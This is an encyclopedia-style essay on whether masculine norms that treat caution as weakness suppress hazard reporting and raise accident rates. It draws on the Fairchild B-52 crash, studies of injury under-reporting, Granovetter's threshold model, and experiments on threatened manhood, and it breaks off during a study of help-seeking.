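# Masculine risk-taking norms and engineering safety culture

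## What masculine norms and safety culture mean

Masculine norms are shared expectations about how a man should behave, such as showing no fear. Safety culture is the shared values and practices that determine how an organisation treats danger. The two interact in jobs like offshore drilling, mining, surgery and test flying, where a worker may win respect by taking risks and lose it by asking for help, admitting a mistake or stopping work.

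A US Air Force case shows what this can look like. On 10 March 1994 Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland flew a B-52 bomber over a range at Yakima, in Washington State, for a photographer on the ground. The minimum altitude was 500 feet, but one photograph caught the aircraft at under 30 feet. When the radar navigator refused to break regulations by opening the bomb doors with live weapons on board, Holland called him "a pussy". *Darker Shades of Blue* (Kern, 1995) bases this account on testimony to the accident board and Kern's own interviews. After the flight the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, tried to have Holland grounded and failed. Holland told another pilot that he did not respect McGeehan "as a man, as a commander, or as a pilot". On 24 June, practising for an air show at Fairchild Air Force Base, Holland took a B-52 into a tight turn around the control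 tower at 250 feet. The aircraft banked past 90 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing all four officers on board, including McGeehan.

So does treating caution as weakness suppress warnings of danger, and does it raise the number of accidents?

The Fairchild case includes both the insults and the crash, but it cannot settle this question because weak command may explain it better than masculinity does. The insults did not silence the crew. The navigators shouted at Holland in the air. The copilot, Captain Eric Jones, reported him the next day and learned that other pilots in the squadron had already refused to fly with him. The complaint went up through McGeehan to the colonel in charge of flying operations, who gave Holland a verbal reprimand, wrote nothing down, did not watch the videotape of the flight and left him flying. Kern puts most of the blame on commanders like this one. The wing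 had four commanders between 1991 and 1994, and those who left did not tell their successors that they had warned Holland. Where crew members did keep quiet, the reason on record is that they thought speaking up was futile. "What was the sense in saying anything?" asked one B-52 pilot, since the senior staff had sat and watched Holland break the rules at the 1991 air show.

### Sex, trait and norm

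People use "masculinity" to mean a worker's sex, a worker's own traits and beliefs, or the norms of the work group. Sex and personal traits, such as a taste for competition, are facts about one person, while norms are what people in a crew or company admire, laugh at, and expect of anyone who joins.

In *Masculinity Contest Culture* (2022), the psychologists Regina and Allen surveyed 494 employed adults and separately recorded each person's gender, how much that person liked to compete, and how far their workplace ran on masculine competition. Any combination is possible. For example, a man who hates competing may work in a highly competitive office. Stergiou-Kita, Lafrance and colleagues (2017), in *Examining theoretical approaches to men and masculinity*, likewise treat the study of differences between men and women and the study of masculine ideals as separate approaches to safety at work.

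The distinction matters because comparing men's and women's injury rates can make masculine norms seem more or less harmful than they are. Suppose that the men in a building firm have twice as many injuries as the women. If the men work on roofs and the women in the office, the difference in their work may explain the entire gap. The 2025 review *Different approaches and their consequences for addressing the occupational health and safety* raises this problem for young workers, whose accident figures depend on which jobs young men and young women hold. If men and women on the same roof have equal injury rates, a masculine norm could still be contributing, since a crew that mocks harness use puts pressure on all its members to go without.

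Individual traits are weak evidence of a norm. Bold people may seek out dangerous jobs and so have more accidents, whatever their workmates admire. A norm can also be strong when hardly anyone believes in it. Each man on a crew may privately want to clip on his harness but assume that the others would laugh. If a questionnaire covered only private beliefs, the men would appear cautious and researchers would miss the norm.

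A person's conduct also does not always follow from his character. Kern relates that during a 1990 exercise on Guam, Colonel Weinman told his aircrews that the next man to break an altitude limit would have to explain in person why he should not be sent home. A year later, when Weinman commanded the wing at Fairchild, he watched Holland exceed the B-52's limits at the base's air show and apparently did nothing. Kern could not explain the difference, and Weinman's personality would not easily explain it either.

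To learn about a norm, a researcher has to compare groups or follow the same people from one group to another. One pilot's insults do not establish what a squadron honours, and the squadron at Fairchild was divided. One aircraft commander said, "Bud [Holland] had his groupies, and then there were the rest of us." Other pilots' imitation of Holland is better evidence. A younger captain who had seen Holland's steep climbs tried one at an air show in Canada, and the bomber slowed to 70 knots, too slow for a B-52 to fly. Another new aircraft commander copied one of Holland's low, steep turns at Roswell, New Mexico. The site commander there grounded him, whereas Holland's superiors had let Holland fly such manoeuvres for years.

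### Four ideas about masculinity

*Hegemonic masculinity* is a pattern of practice that keeps men dominant over women. The concept grew out of research on inequality in Australian high schools in the early 1980s. The pattern includes what Connell and Messerschmidt (2005) call "the currently most honored way of being a man". Perhaps only a few men live up to it, but all men have to place themselves in relation to it. "Hegemony", a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, means ascendancy through culture, institutions and persuasion, though force may support it. *Hegemonic Masculinity* gives the example of Aleksandr Stakhanov, a Soviet miner who cut a record 102 tons of coal in a day in 1935. The state made a hero of him, and other workers scrambled to beat his record. The famous record-breakers had a good deal of help from workmates whom nobody mentioned, so an ideal can evidently drive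 men to exert themselves even when no man has met it unaided.

Connell and Messerschmidt accept the criticism that writers often label men's bad behaviour masculinity and then use masculinity to explain that behaviour. The criticism bears on all writing about masculinity and accidents. If reckless flying were the only evidence of a reckless norm at Fairchild, citing the norm would not explain the flying. Showing that the norm exists requires separate evidence, such as whom people admire, what they joke about and who gets promoted. Yang (2020), in *What's Hegemonic about Hegemonic Masculinity?*, objects that scholars dwell on the concept's regressive side and overlook its progressive potential. In principle, a crew could honour the man who stops the job, a possibility explored in fieldwork on oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico.

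Sociologists use the phrase *doing gender* to describe gender as something people do in front of one another. In *Doing Gender*, West and Zimmerman (1987) distinguish sex, which rests on agreed biological criteria, from sex category, which is what other people take a person to be in daily life. They define gender as managing one's conduct to fit ideas about what suits that category, and say it is "not a set of traits, nor a variable, nor a role". It also needs an audience, real or imagined. A roofer may wear his harness when he is alone and leave it off when the crew is watching, though his sex and personality stay the same. This account is hard to reconcile with masculinity surveys that give each worker a score, since a score treats gender as a trait.

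*Precarious manhood* is a psychological hypothesis about why the audience matters so much. Vandello and Bosson (2013) argue in *Hard Won and Easily Lost* that people tend to see womanhood as the result of a natural and permanent change, and manhood as a status that a man has to earn, can lose, and keeps through deeds that others can verify. A challenge to that status should therefore make him anxious. He can answer it by taking a visible risk, but not as well by quietly checking a valve, which nobody sees.

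A *masculinity contest culture* is a workplace culture in which people gain status by displaying masculinity and beating others at it. Berdahl, Cooper and colleagues introduced the term in *Work as a Masculinity Contest* (2018). The contest is zero-sum, so one person's standing rises as another's falls. Regina and Allen describe the four norms of this culture.

- "Show no weakness": people hide doubt, humility and any emotion that others might call feminine. A trainee on a drilling rig does not admit that he has never used the winch.
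- "Strength and stamina": size, strength and endurance earn respect. A surgeon boasts of operating after a night without sleep.
- "Put work first": family and private life must not interfere with the job. An engineer misses a birth to be at a launch, and his manager praises him for it.
- "Dog eat dog": colleagues are rivals to defeat. A pilot keeps quiet about a fault he has found, because the next man's bad flight will improve his own ranking.

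Masculine norms affect women as well as men. The review *Workplace interventions that aim to improve employee health and well-being* defines them as "culturally accepted rules and standards that guide and constrain masculine behaviours", and suggests that in male-dominated jobs they may harm the health of both sexes. Women can also enforce them. OceanGate operated the submersible Titan, which imploded in June 2023, killing five people. A former contractor, Antonella Wilby, testified that she had passed on a customer's worry about a loud bang during a 2022 dive, and that another woman, Amber Bay, a director of the company, told her she lacked an "explorer mindset". According to Wilby's testimony, quoted in Good Morning America's *Submersible expert who went on early Titan dive*, Bay also said, "We're innovative and we're cowboys." Bay disputed the story and, according to GeekWire, said she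 did not recall the remark. Even if Wilby's version is accurate, it is hard to know whether "cowboys" referred to manhood or only to ordinary start-up bravado. People at OceanGate also had a more straightforward reason to keep quiet. A Coast Guard report, covered by CBS News, found that the company used firings and the threat of firing to discourage people from raising safety concerns.

Some traits that people call masculine also save lives. At Yakima, Captain Jones repeatedly told Holland to climb. Holland did not, so Jones grabbed the control yoke and pulled. He judged that they cleared the ridge by about 15 feet; another crew member put it at about three. His action was decisive, physical and insubordinate, and it probably kept everyone on board alive. Afterwards Jones vowed that he was ready to "fall on my sword" before he or his crew flew with Holland again, using a soldier's language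 to refuse a risk. The norm at issue in safety research is the narrower one that caution, doubt or a request for help counts against a man.

### The vocabulary of safety

Safety researchers have their own terms, several of which sound alike.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | The shared values and practices that decide how an organisation treats danger | Fairchild's commanders kept Holland as head of flying standards after he broke those standards in front of them |
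| Safety climate | Workers' current perceptions of how much safety counts, usually from a survey | Most of a crew disagree that "my supervisor would stop an unsafe job" |
| Hazard report | A worker's notice of a danger before anyone comes to harm | A flight surgeon at Fairchild took his worries about Holland to the wing's safety chief before the air show |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | The B-52 cleared the ridge at Yakima |
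| Incident rate | Harmful events on record per unit of work, such as injuries per 200,000 hours | A factory with six injuries on record in 400,000 hours has a rate of three |
| Underreporting | The gap between the events that occur and those on record | A roofer cuts his hand at work and tells the doctor he did it at home |
| Psychological safety | The shared belief that a team member can speak up or admit error without punishment or humiliation | A trainee surgeon says she is unsure which vessel she is looking at, and the team stops to check |
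| Promotive voice | Speaking up to propose an improvement | A pilot suggests that departing commanders leave their successors a file of known problems |
| Prohibitive voice | Speaking up to warn of harm or to stop something | Jones tells Holland to climb |
| Process safety | The prevention of rare large failures such as explosions, as opposed to everyday injuries | A refinery worker tests a pressure-relief valve |

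The injury rate is the number of recorded injuries multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. 200,000 hours is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. The rate is a poor measure of process safety because a plant can go years without a recorded injury while a valve corrodes and gets closer to failing.

Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture because researchers can ask workers about it directly in a survey. But climate reflects workers' perceptions, and a crew may think well of a company that has avoided accidents only by luck.

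Counts of hazard reports are even harder to interpret, because they depend on both how many hazards there are and what share of them workers report. Ten reports could mean 20 hazards at a site where workers report half of them, or 100 at a site where they report a tenth. Injury records have the same problem. If injuries rise from 10 to 15 while the share recorded falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the official count drops from eight to six, and the site looks safer.

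People can also speak up when psychological safety is low, as Jones did in a cockpit where Holland, the pilot, laughed at warnings. Earlier in the flight, Jones had pretended to be ill and Holland climbed for a while, but a count of hazard reports would not include this indirect attempt.

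## How treating caution as weakness could hide hazards and cause accidents

A crew that treats caution as weakness may have more accidents because its members take more risks and keep quiet about hazards that someone could have fixed. When they also don't report injuries, a company's most dangerous site can look like one of its safest in the records.

### From the norm to the injury

Stergiou-Kita, Mansfield and colleagues (2015), in *Danger zone*, reviewed research on masculinity and safety in dangerous, male-dominated jobs. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *7.4 Race, Gender and Health*, counts 96 studies in the review and lists its five themes:

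- celebrating heroism, physical strength and stoicism
- accepting risk as normal
- accepting injury and pain as normal
- showing self-reliance, and resisting help and authority
- labour market forces and pressure to produce

According to the chapter, these themes combine to make men take more risks, under-report incidents, work through pain, reject help and break safety rules. Pressure to produce is not a masculine norm, though, and might cause much of this behaviour by itself. The reviewers were looking for themes and gaps in the research, so their list is best read as a set of hypotheses. It does not show how many injuries each theme accounts for.

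A new man on a roofing crew might walk along the ridge without a harness to prove himself to his workmates, and win their approval. A week later, another man might do it carrying a stack of tiles, because walking the ridge no longer impresses anyone. If nobody falls for a month, this becomes the ordinary way to cross the roof. Such escalation fits the idea of precarious manhood. *MANdatory* (Van Laar, Van Rossum and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that men compensate when something threatens their masculinity, for example by taking financial risks or avoiding behaviour that looks feminine. However, evidence about financial risks may not apply to physical ones.

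Men can also get hurt without any bravado, because they won't ask for help. A fitter may lift a heavy pump alone because asking for a second man would mean admitting that he cannot manage it. Wearing protective equipment can be awkward for the same reason. A man who puts on a respirator when nobody else has shows the crew that the dust worries him, but if he goes without one, he breathes in more dust. Hollingdale's *(En)gendering safety* cites research in which workers in male-dominated trades often felt that safety measures clashed with the culture of their trade.

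*What's gender got to do with it* (Stergiou-Kita, Mansfield and colleagues, 2016) drew on interviews with 12 workers who had suffered electrical injuries and 12 employers' representatives. Wanting to look strong and responsible, and worrying about losing their jobs, could lead men not to report accidents, not to admit difficulties after returning to work, and not to ask for support. Some workers' attachment to their role could also lead them to return too early. An electrician who hides a shock may work for weeks with a weak hand, and the faulty panel stays live, which endangers the next person who opens it.

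Reporting a hazard is harder to justify to a sceptical crew when nobody has been hurt yet. Suppose a scaffolder notices a loose board. If he reports it, work stops for an hour and the crew thinks he worries too much, but if he steps over it, probably nothing happens. He can never show that his report prevented an accident, so even a mild fear of looking timid could keep him quiet.

Mockery makes this worse because it affects people who aren't its target. Everyone who hears a foreman laugh at a hazard report learns to expect the same response if they make one.

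### How ridicule of one person can silence a group

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how a small change in one person can produce a large change in a group. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks.

Suppose ten engineers at a design review all privately think that a seal is unsafe, but each will object only after a certain number of colleagues have. These thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one engineer at each number. The engineer with threshold 0 objects first, which prompts the engineer with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have objected.

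Now suppose somebody at the previous meeting laughed at the first engineer for fussing. He still thinks the seal is unsafe, but now he waits for one other person to speak first. The thresholds are now 1, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Their average has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nobody speaks because everybody is waiting for somebody else.

Granovetter writes the process as *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], where *r*(*t*) is the proportion of the group that has acted by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or lower. The process starts in the first meeting because *F*(0) is one tenth, but it never starts in the second because *F*(0) is zero.

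Granovetter gives the example of a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds, the number of others who must be rioting before each person joins in, run from 0 to 99. All of them end up rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the riot stops at a single rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter says newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Similarly, a manager who hears no objection at the design review may wrongly think that the engineers are satisfied, and an outsider may wrongly think that they are cowards.

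If the person chairing the meeting voices a doubt, both engineers with a threshold of 1 speak and the rest follow. If the ridicule had raised everyone's threshold by two, the chair's doubt alone would not be enough to get the others to speak.

All this depends on people seeing one another act. At Fairchild, Captain Jones did not learn until he made his own complaint that other pilots had refused to fly with Holland, so their refusals could not have encouraged him. Confidential hazard forms protect the reporter from ridicule, but they also prevent colleagues from finding out that anyone else has objected.

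Granovetter deliberately does not explain where people's preferences come from. A threat of dismissal could raise the first engineer's threshold just as a joke does, and the silence would look the same.

### Why recorded incidents mislead

Comparing injury records at sites with strong and weak masculine norms may not be a reliable test of these effects, because the norms may influence which injuries are recorded as well as how many occur.

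Imagine two sites with 200 hazards each. At both, managers fix 90 per cent of the hazards that workers report, and 10 per cent of the unfixed hazards injure someone. The sites differ only in how many of the hazards their workers report.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 200 | 200 |
| Hazards that workers report | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| Hazards that managers fix | 144 | 36 |
| Hazards that remain | 56 | 164 |
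| True injuries | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| Share of injuries that workers report | 90% | 30% |
| Recorded injuries | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The true number of injuries equals *H* × (1 − *rf*) × *p*, where *H* is the number of hazards, *r* is the share of hazards that workers report, *f* is the share of reported hazards that managers fix, and *p* is the chance that an unfixed hazard injures someone. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the share of injuries that workers report.

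Site B has almost three times as many injuries as site A but a slightly better safety record. Counting hazard reports would make the comparison more misleading, because site A would appear to have four times as many hazards as site B.

Risk-taking may not show up in the injury record either. If workers at site B also work without harnesses, so that 15 per cent of unfixed hazards injure someone, true injuries rise to 24.6. If the workers then report only a fifth of these, the site still records 4.9.

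Recorded injuries can even rise when a site becomes safer. Suppose a new manager at site B stops the mockery, and workers begin to report half of all hazards and 60 per cent of injuries. With workers wearing harnesses, true injuries fall from 16.4 to 11, but recorded injuries rise from 4.9 to 6.6. If head office judges the manager by recorded injuries, he will be in trouble even though he has made the site safer.

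The reporting rates in this example are invented, but real ones can be just as low. Kyung, Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 American studies in *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (2023) and found that between 20 and 91 per cent of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses to management or to workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work. The range is wide partly because researchers asked about different conditions, such as needlestick injuries or back pain, over periods from three months to a whole career.

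Comparing two sets of records can expose unreported injuries. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier research in which workers' compensation claims from the 433 firms that built Denver International Airport gave an injury rate twice the official rate for construction in that area. Deaths are also much harder to hide than cuts and strains, so a site with few recorded injuries but several deaths deserves suspicion.

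The best-known demonstration of the problem is Edmondson's (1996) study of eight units in two urban teaching hospitals, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She expected units with better leaders to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

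Units with better leaders had more detected errors. Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

Edmondson's explanation is that staff under good managers were more willing to report errors. Errors that came to light only through voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that chart review also found. If staff under good managers had really made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. Drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to leadership, which makes it less likely that the well-led units simply had more vulnerable patients.

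A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error counts, watched each unit at work and ranked the eight by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a staff member in a more open unit who trusted colleagues "not to make me feel worse than I do already" after a mistake.

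Eight units are very few, and a direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with detected errors, 0.55, which was not significant. Edmondson also could not separate errors made from errors detected, so she did not show that open units were safer. They plausibly were, since many people have a chance to catch a drug error. In the case that opens her paper, a nurse found a bag of lidocaine, an anaesthetic, hanging in place of heparin, which prevents blood clots. The patient had arrived more than 24 hours earlier, and at least six health workers had shared responsibility for the patient's care since then. A colleague who is willing to say that a bag looks wrong can prevent harm, but also increases the number of detected errors.

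### Rival explanations

Most nurses are women, and Edmondson needed only a harsh manager to explain why nurses hid their mistakes. The same could be true on an oil rig, where masculine talk may be real but have little to do with why people keep quiet. Money, haste and familiarity with danger could produce the same behaviour.

| Rival explanation | How it would work | Would favour the rival | Would favour masculinity |
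|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Superiors can punish or ignore anyone who speaks up | Workers admit mistakes to their equals but not to the boss | Workers hide mistakes from equals too, and foremen hide theirs from the crew |
| Fear for pay or job | A report may cost wages or the next contract | Reports rise once pay and jobs are secure | Reports stay low despite secure pay if workmates would find out |
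| Production pressure | Safe methods take too long | Workers take risks that save time, and stop in slack weeks | Workers take risks that save no time, mostly when others are watching |
| Habituation to danger | After years without harm, people stop noticing | Experienced workers cannot name the hazards around them, even in private | Workers privately name hazards that they have never reported |

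No single observation in the table would prove the masculinity account. Workers who can name hazards in private still recognize them, but fear of the boss may keep them quiet at work. An audience effect could come from an ordinary wish to look competent, which women share. To show that masculinity plays a part, a researcher would also need evidence that the crew sees caution as unmanly, and that reporting or risk-taking changes with that attitude while the boss, the pay and the schedule stay the same.

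There is good evidence that fear for pay or the job keeps some workers from reporting injuries. Moore and colleagues surveyed 135 American pipe-trade workers, nearly all men, and 36 said they had at some time not reported a work injury. A quarter of those 36 had been afraid that no contractor would hire them again, and 22 per cent had feared losing their current job. Only three men, or 8 per cent, ticked concern about "being kidded by co-workers as not being tough enough". This counts against the masculinity account, but less than it first appears, because a man who is afraid of seeming weak may not want to say so on a form. In focus groups with 26 other workers, teasing about toughness was one of the six reasons for not reporting that the groups agreed on.

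Discipline may discourage injury reporting even more than teasing does. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. At sites that punished injured workers or threatened to, 24 per cent of apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48 per cent elsewhere. Only about 70 apprentices worked at such sites, which may also have differed from the others in other ways.

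The evidence on safety bonuses is mixed. Apprentices at sites that rewarded injury-free work described somewhat more reporting than other apprentices did. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* describes a factory where bonuses and a management target of no reported injuries seemed to discourage reports. Thirty per cent of workers there had lost time or needed lighter duties because of their ailments, but only 5 per cent had an injury in the official log.

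In their comments, the apprentices mentioned production pressure more often than any other influence on safety. One wrote, "Safety goes out the window when a rush is put on us." If the masculinity account is right, we would also expect complaints about showing off, but young carpenters may not criticise their friends when answering an open question about safety.

Nursing research beyond Edmondson's study of eight units also supports hierarchy as an explanation. *A study of error reporting by nurses* (Munn, Lynn and Knafl, 2023), which surveyed more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, linked speaking up about errors to psychological safety and to leaders who include their staff. Leaders are therefore important, but this does not rule out masculinity as a factor, because a leader may decide whether caution is respected or ridiculed.

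Habituation is the hardest to separate from a masculine norm of stoicism. Nearly half of the men in Moore's study who had hidden an injury agreed that pain was "a natural part of the job". They might have been proud of enduring it or merely used to it. The same attitude appears among Las Vegas hotel room cleaners, 99 per cent of them women, in a study reviewed by Kyung and colleagues. Two thirds of the cleaners who had pain from their work had not told management, some because they saw the pain as minor or part of the job. So accepting pain is not by itself evidence of a masculine norm. Whole organisations can also become used to danger, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger launch.

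Comparisons of men and women don't consistently show that men are less likely to report injuries or symptoms. Kyung and colleagues reviewed one survey in which male trainee surgeons were less likely than female ones to report needlestick injuries, and another in which they were more likely to. Among cleaners in California, women were less likely than men to report symptoms from chemicals.

Mieke Koehoorn, a researcher on work and health, points out in UBC News' *Men's work often comes with high risk* (2016) that deaths and severe injuries fall largely on men in lower socio-economic groups. These men may take dangerous jobs because they need the money, whatever they think about courage.

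But earning money can be part of what is expected of a man. In *You see this thing is hard… ey, this thing is painful*, mineworkers at Marikana in South Africa described facing danger at work every day while being expected, as men, to provide for their families. A miner who hides an injury to keep his wages may be protecting both his income and his standing as a provider. Guaranteed sick pay would remove both motives, so a rise in reports afterwards would not show which one had kept miners quiet. It could still help test the narrower idea that men keep quiet to avoid looking weak, because sick pay would not stop workmates from mocking them.

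The effect of one cause can also depend on another. Suppose that reporting an injury is worth five points to a worker, and that ridicule and the risk to his job each count three points against it. He would report if he faced only one of these, but not both. His employer could get him to report by either protecting his job or stopping the ridicule, and a researcher who tried only one remedy might think it had removed the sole cause.

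## Experiments on threatened manhood, risk-taking and speaking up

Randomised experiments can separate the effects of masculinity from those of money, hierarchy and haste, which injury records cannot do. If researchers choose at random which men receive a challenge to their manhood, the two groups should start out alike on average in temperament, income and everything else. Any later difference in how they gamble or drive must then come from the challenge or from chance.

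Psychologists have used this method to test whether men take more risks when something threatens their manhood, and whether people think less of a man who asks for help.

### Threats to manhood and risk-taking

*Intrepid, Imprudent, or Impetuous?* (Weaver, Vandello and Bosson, 2013) reports two experiments on men's financial decisions. In the first, 19 heterosexual male students tested a fruit-scented hand lotion in a pink bottle, and 19 others tested a power drill. Then, in what looked like a separate study, each man received $5 and had five chances to bet up to $1 on whether a die would land odd or even. The men who had tested the lotion tended to bet more over the first four rounds, and more often bet the full dollar. Because the odds were even, a larger bet increased the amount a man could win or lose but not his expected winnings.

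In the second experiment, 73 men recalled either two or ten occasions when they had behaved like a "real man". Most men find it hard to think of ten, which is supposed to make them doubt their manhood. They then chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. Half of each group expected to have to justify their choices in public. The men who had to recall ten occasions and expected an audience gave up about three times as much money as the others, but the threat made no such difference when the choices were private.

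The theory of precarious manhood predicts this, but the second experiment measured impatience rather than risk-taking. The experimenters filmed everyone in the die game, so that experiment cannot show whether an audience makes men bolder.

Neither experiment had a neutral group, another weakness that Jarrett (2012) points out in *Threaten a man's masculinity and he becomes a short-sighted risk taker*. Perhaps the lotion did nothing and the power drill made men feel secure enough to bet less.

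In *Masculinity causes speeding in young men*, Schmid Mast, Sieverding and colleagues (2008) put 83 male students in a driving simulator for eight minutes and told them the study was about distraction. The car radio played a word every three seconds, and the men had to flash their headlights whenever they heard "timetable". For one group, about half of the words were typically masculine, such as "father", "suit" and "strong". A second group heard feminine words such as "lipstick" instead, and a third heard neutral words such as "rent".

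All three groups drove faster in the last two minutes than in the first two. The average increase was 7.1 km/h after masculine words, 3.9 after neutral words and 3.2 after feminine words. The effect size, *d*, for the difference between the masculine and neutral groups was 0.65. *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and this value means that the average man in the masculine group sped up more than about 74 per cent of the neutral group did.

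None of the drivers guessed the purpose of the words. However, nobody had threatened their manhood, and they had no audience to impress. The result suggests that young men associate masculinity with speed, which is a different mechanism from defending one's status. The experiment also relies on priming, the use of subtle cues to change people's behaviour without their noticing. In 2012 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned in an open letter that replication was a major problem for priming research.

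D'Acunto (2013), in *Identity, Overconfidence and Investment Decisions*, used much less subtle cues. In his first experiment, 320 American men and women on an online job platform read a text about masculine behaviour, feminine behaviour or relaxation, and then described a time when they had acted that way. Before and after this task, they chose repeatedly between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of winning a prize. For men, writing about their own feminine behaviour served as the threat to manhood.

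The number of times men chose the gamble per set of choices rose by 0.55 in the threatened group, relative to the relaxation group, and by 0.53 among men who had written about masculine behaviour. Women's choices did not change significantly. In a later experiment, people managed a virtual $100 for somebody else. Men reminded of their masculinity put about $35 more than other men into an investment that would lose money on average.

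Reminding a man of his masculinity and threatening it had almost the same effect, which is awkward for the theory. If both make men bolder, nearly any increase in risk-taking would fit the theory, and Weaver's power drill should have encouraged betting too. The results are also fragile. An earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues (2010) found that reminders of gender did not affect risk-taking by either sex. D'Acunto attributes the difference to his stronger cues and to measuring each person's choices beforehand. That measurement is legitimate, since it allows for some people being bolder to begin with, but without it his own results become "insignificant or barely significant".

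A few experiments come closer to physical danger. Kachel, Bloch and colleagues (2024), in *Gaining masculine power through guns?*, gave 168 men in Florida a difficult quiz on stereotypically masculine and feminine topics, then told each man, at random, that he had scored like the average American woman or man. Those told they had scored like a woman expressed more favourable attitudes to guns (*d* = 0.33), and 65 per cent of them accepted a free voucher for a shooting range, against 51 per cent of the others.

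Kachel and colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, but they used one-sided tests. The difference in vouchers would not be significant under the usual two-sided test. When they excluded men who had seemed suspicious of the quiz, neither difference was significant even under the one-sided tests. This exclusion is questionable, however, because threatened men were more often suspicious, and dismissing the quiz may be a way of defending one's manhood. In any case, taking a beginner's firearms lesson is not reckless.

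In the three experiments in *Precarious Manhood and Displays of Physical Aggression* (2009), men whose manhood was threatened punched a pad harder and chose boxing over a puzzle more often. According to Duke University's *Be a Man* (2021), aggressive reactions are most likely in younger men whose sense of masculinity depends heavily on what others think. If risk-taking works the same way, apprentices on a site should be affected more than veterans. But D'Acunto found that reminders of masculinity had no greater effect on the youngest men than on older ones.

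### Selective reporting and failed replications

Lorenz, Hüther, Steffens and colleagues pooled 123 experiments on 19,448 men in *Masculinity Threat in Heterosexual Men* (2026). The average effect of a threat was *d* = 0.45 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 0.51). This average covers every outcome the experimenters measured, so it is not an estimate of the effect on risk-taking. The strongest effects were on men's emotions and on how masculine they felt. *What happens when men don't feel "man enough"?*, a summary from the lead author's university, RPTU, lists risk-taking among the reactions and adds that the pressure to appear masculine grows when other people are present.

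The effects weakened after a man's first response, apparently because someone who has just shown that he is tough feels less need to show it again. On a roofing crew, this would make each man less likely to try to outdo the last, unless the mockery starts again every morning.

The average of 0.45 may be too high, because it comes from published studies, many of them small. If the true effect on betting is 0.45, an experiment with 19 men in each group, like the die game, would get a statistically significant result only about one time in four. To get a significant result four times in five, it would need about 78 men in each group. With 19 per group, only an observed difference of at least about 0.66 is significant, so if journals publish mostly significant results, the published studies will overstate the effect.

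*How credible is the experimental evidence on precarious manhood?*, a preprint, applied a method called z-curve to 452 statistical tests from 188 samples. The method uses the distribution of published results to estimate how many unsuccessful tests are missing and how many of the successes would replicate. The results indicated substantial selective reporting and only moderate replicability. Preregistered studies looked more trustworthy than others. Evidence about behaviour was weaker than evidence about thoughts and feelings. Tests of whether one condition changes the effect of another were also less credible than simple comparisons, which casts some doubt on Weaver's finding that the threat mattered only in public.

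The preprint recommends judging past findings by a stricter threshold. If there were no effect, the chance of a result at least as large as the one found should be below 1 per cent, instead of the usual 5 per cent. D'Acunto's two results on gambles, at roughly 2 and 3 per cent, would not meet that threshold.

Two attempts to repeat well-known experiments have failed outright. In two experiments, Willer and colleagues (2013) gave university students false scores in the masculine or feminine range of a personality questionnaire. Men who received the feminine score became more supportive of war, more hostile to homosexuality and keener to buy an SUV. Each experiment included only 40 to 51 men. Gothreau and Haas (2026), in *A Replication and Extension of Willer et al. (2013), Overdoing Gender*, repeated the procedure with 2,073 men from a nationally representative American sample and found none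 of these effects. They also tried keeping the false score within 20 points of the real one, in case men had not believed the feedback, but this made no consistent difference.

*Defensive Reactions to Masculinity Threat* (Glick, Gangl and colleagues, 2007) reported that threatened men felt more negative about effeminate gay men. In the other failed replication, Lundebrek and colleagues repeated this study in 2018 and found that the threatening feedback had no effect.

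Both replications measured attitudes, so they do not directly contradict the experiments on betting or driving. But they weaken the general claim that men respond to a threat by exaggerating their masculinity. The original studies were also about as small as Weaver's.

A defender of the theory could reply that a man answering an online survey at home has nobody to impress. Gothreau and Haas think this explanation is unlikely, partly because the attentive men in their sample reacted no more than the inattentive ones. They argue that if it were true, threats to masculinity would matter only in a narrow set of circumstances. Those might still include a building site, where the threat comes in person from people whose opinions matter to him.

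### Whether caution costs men status

Men have a reason to hide doubt if other people rate them lower for showing it. In *Are male leaders penalized for seeking help?*, Rosette, Mueller and Lebel (2015) first studied this among business students on mountaineering and sailing trips to places such as Antarctica, Patagonia and Kilimanjaro. The organisers chose a "leader of the day" at random. Afterwards 38 men and 27 women rated one another. Some judged how much each leader had asked for help, and others judged each leader's competence.

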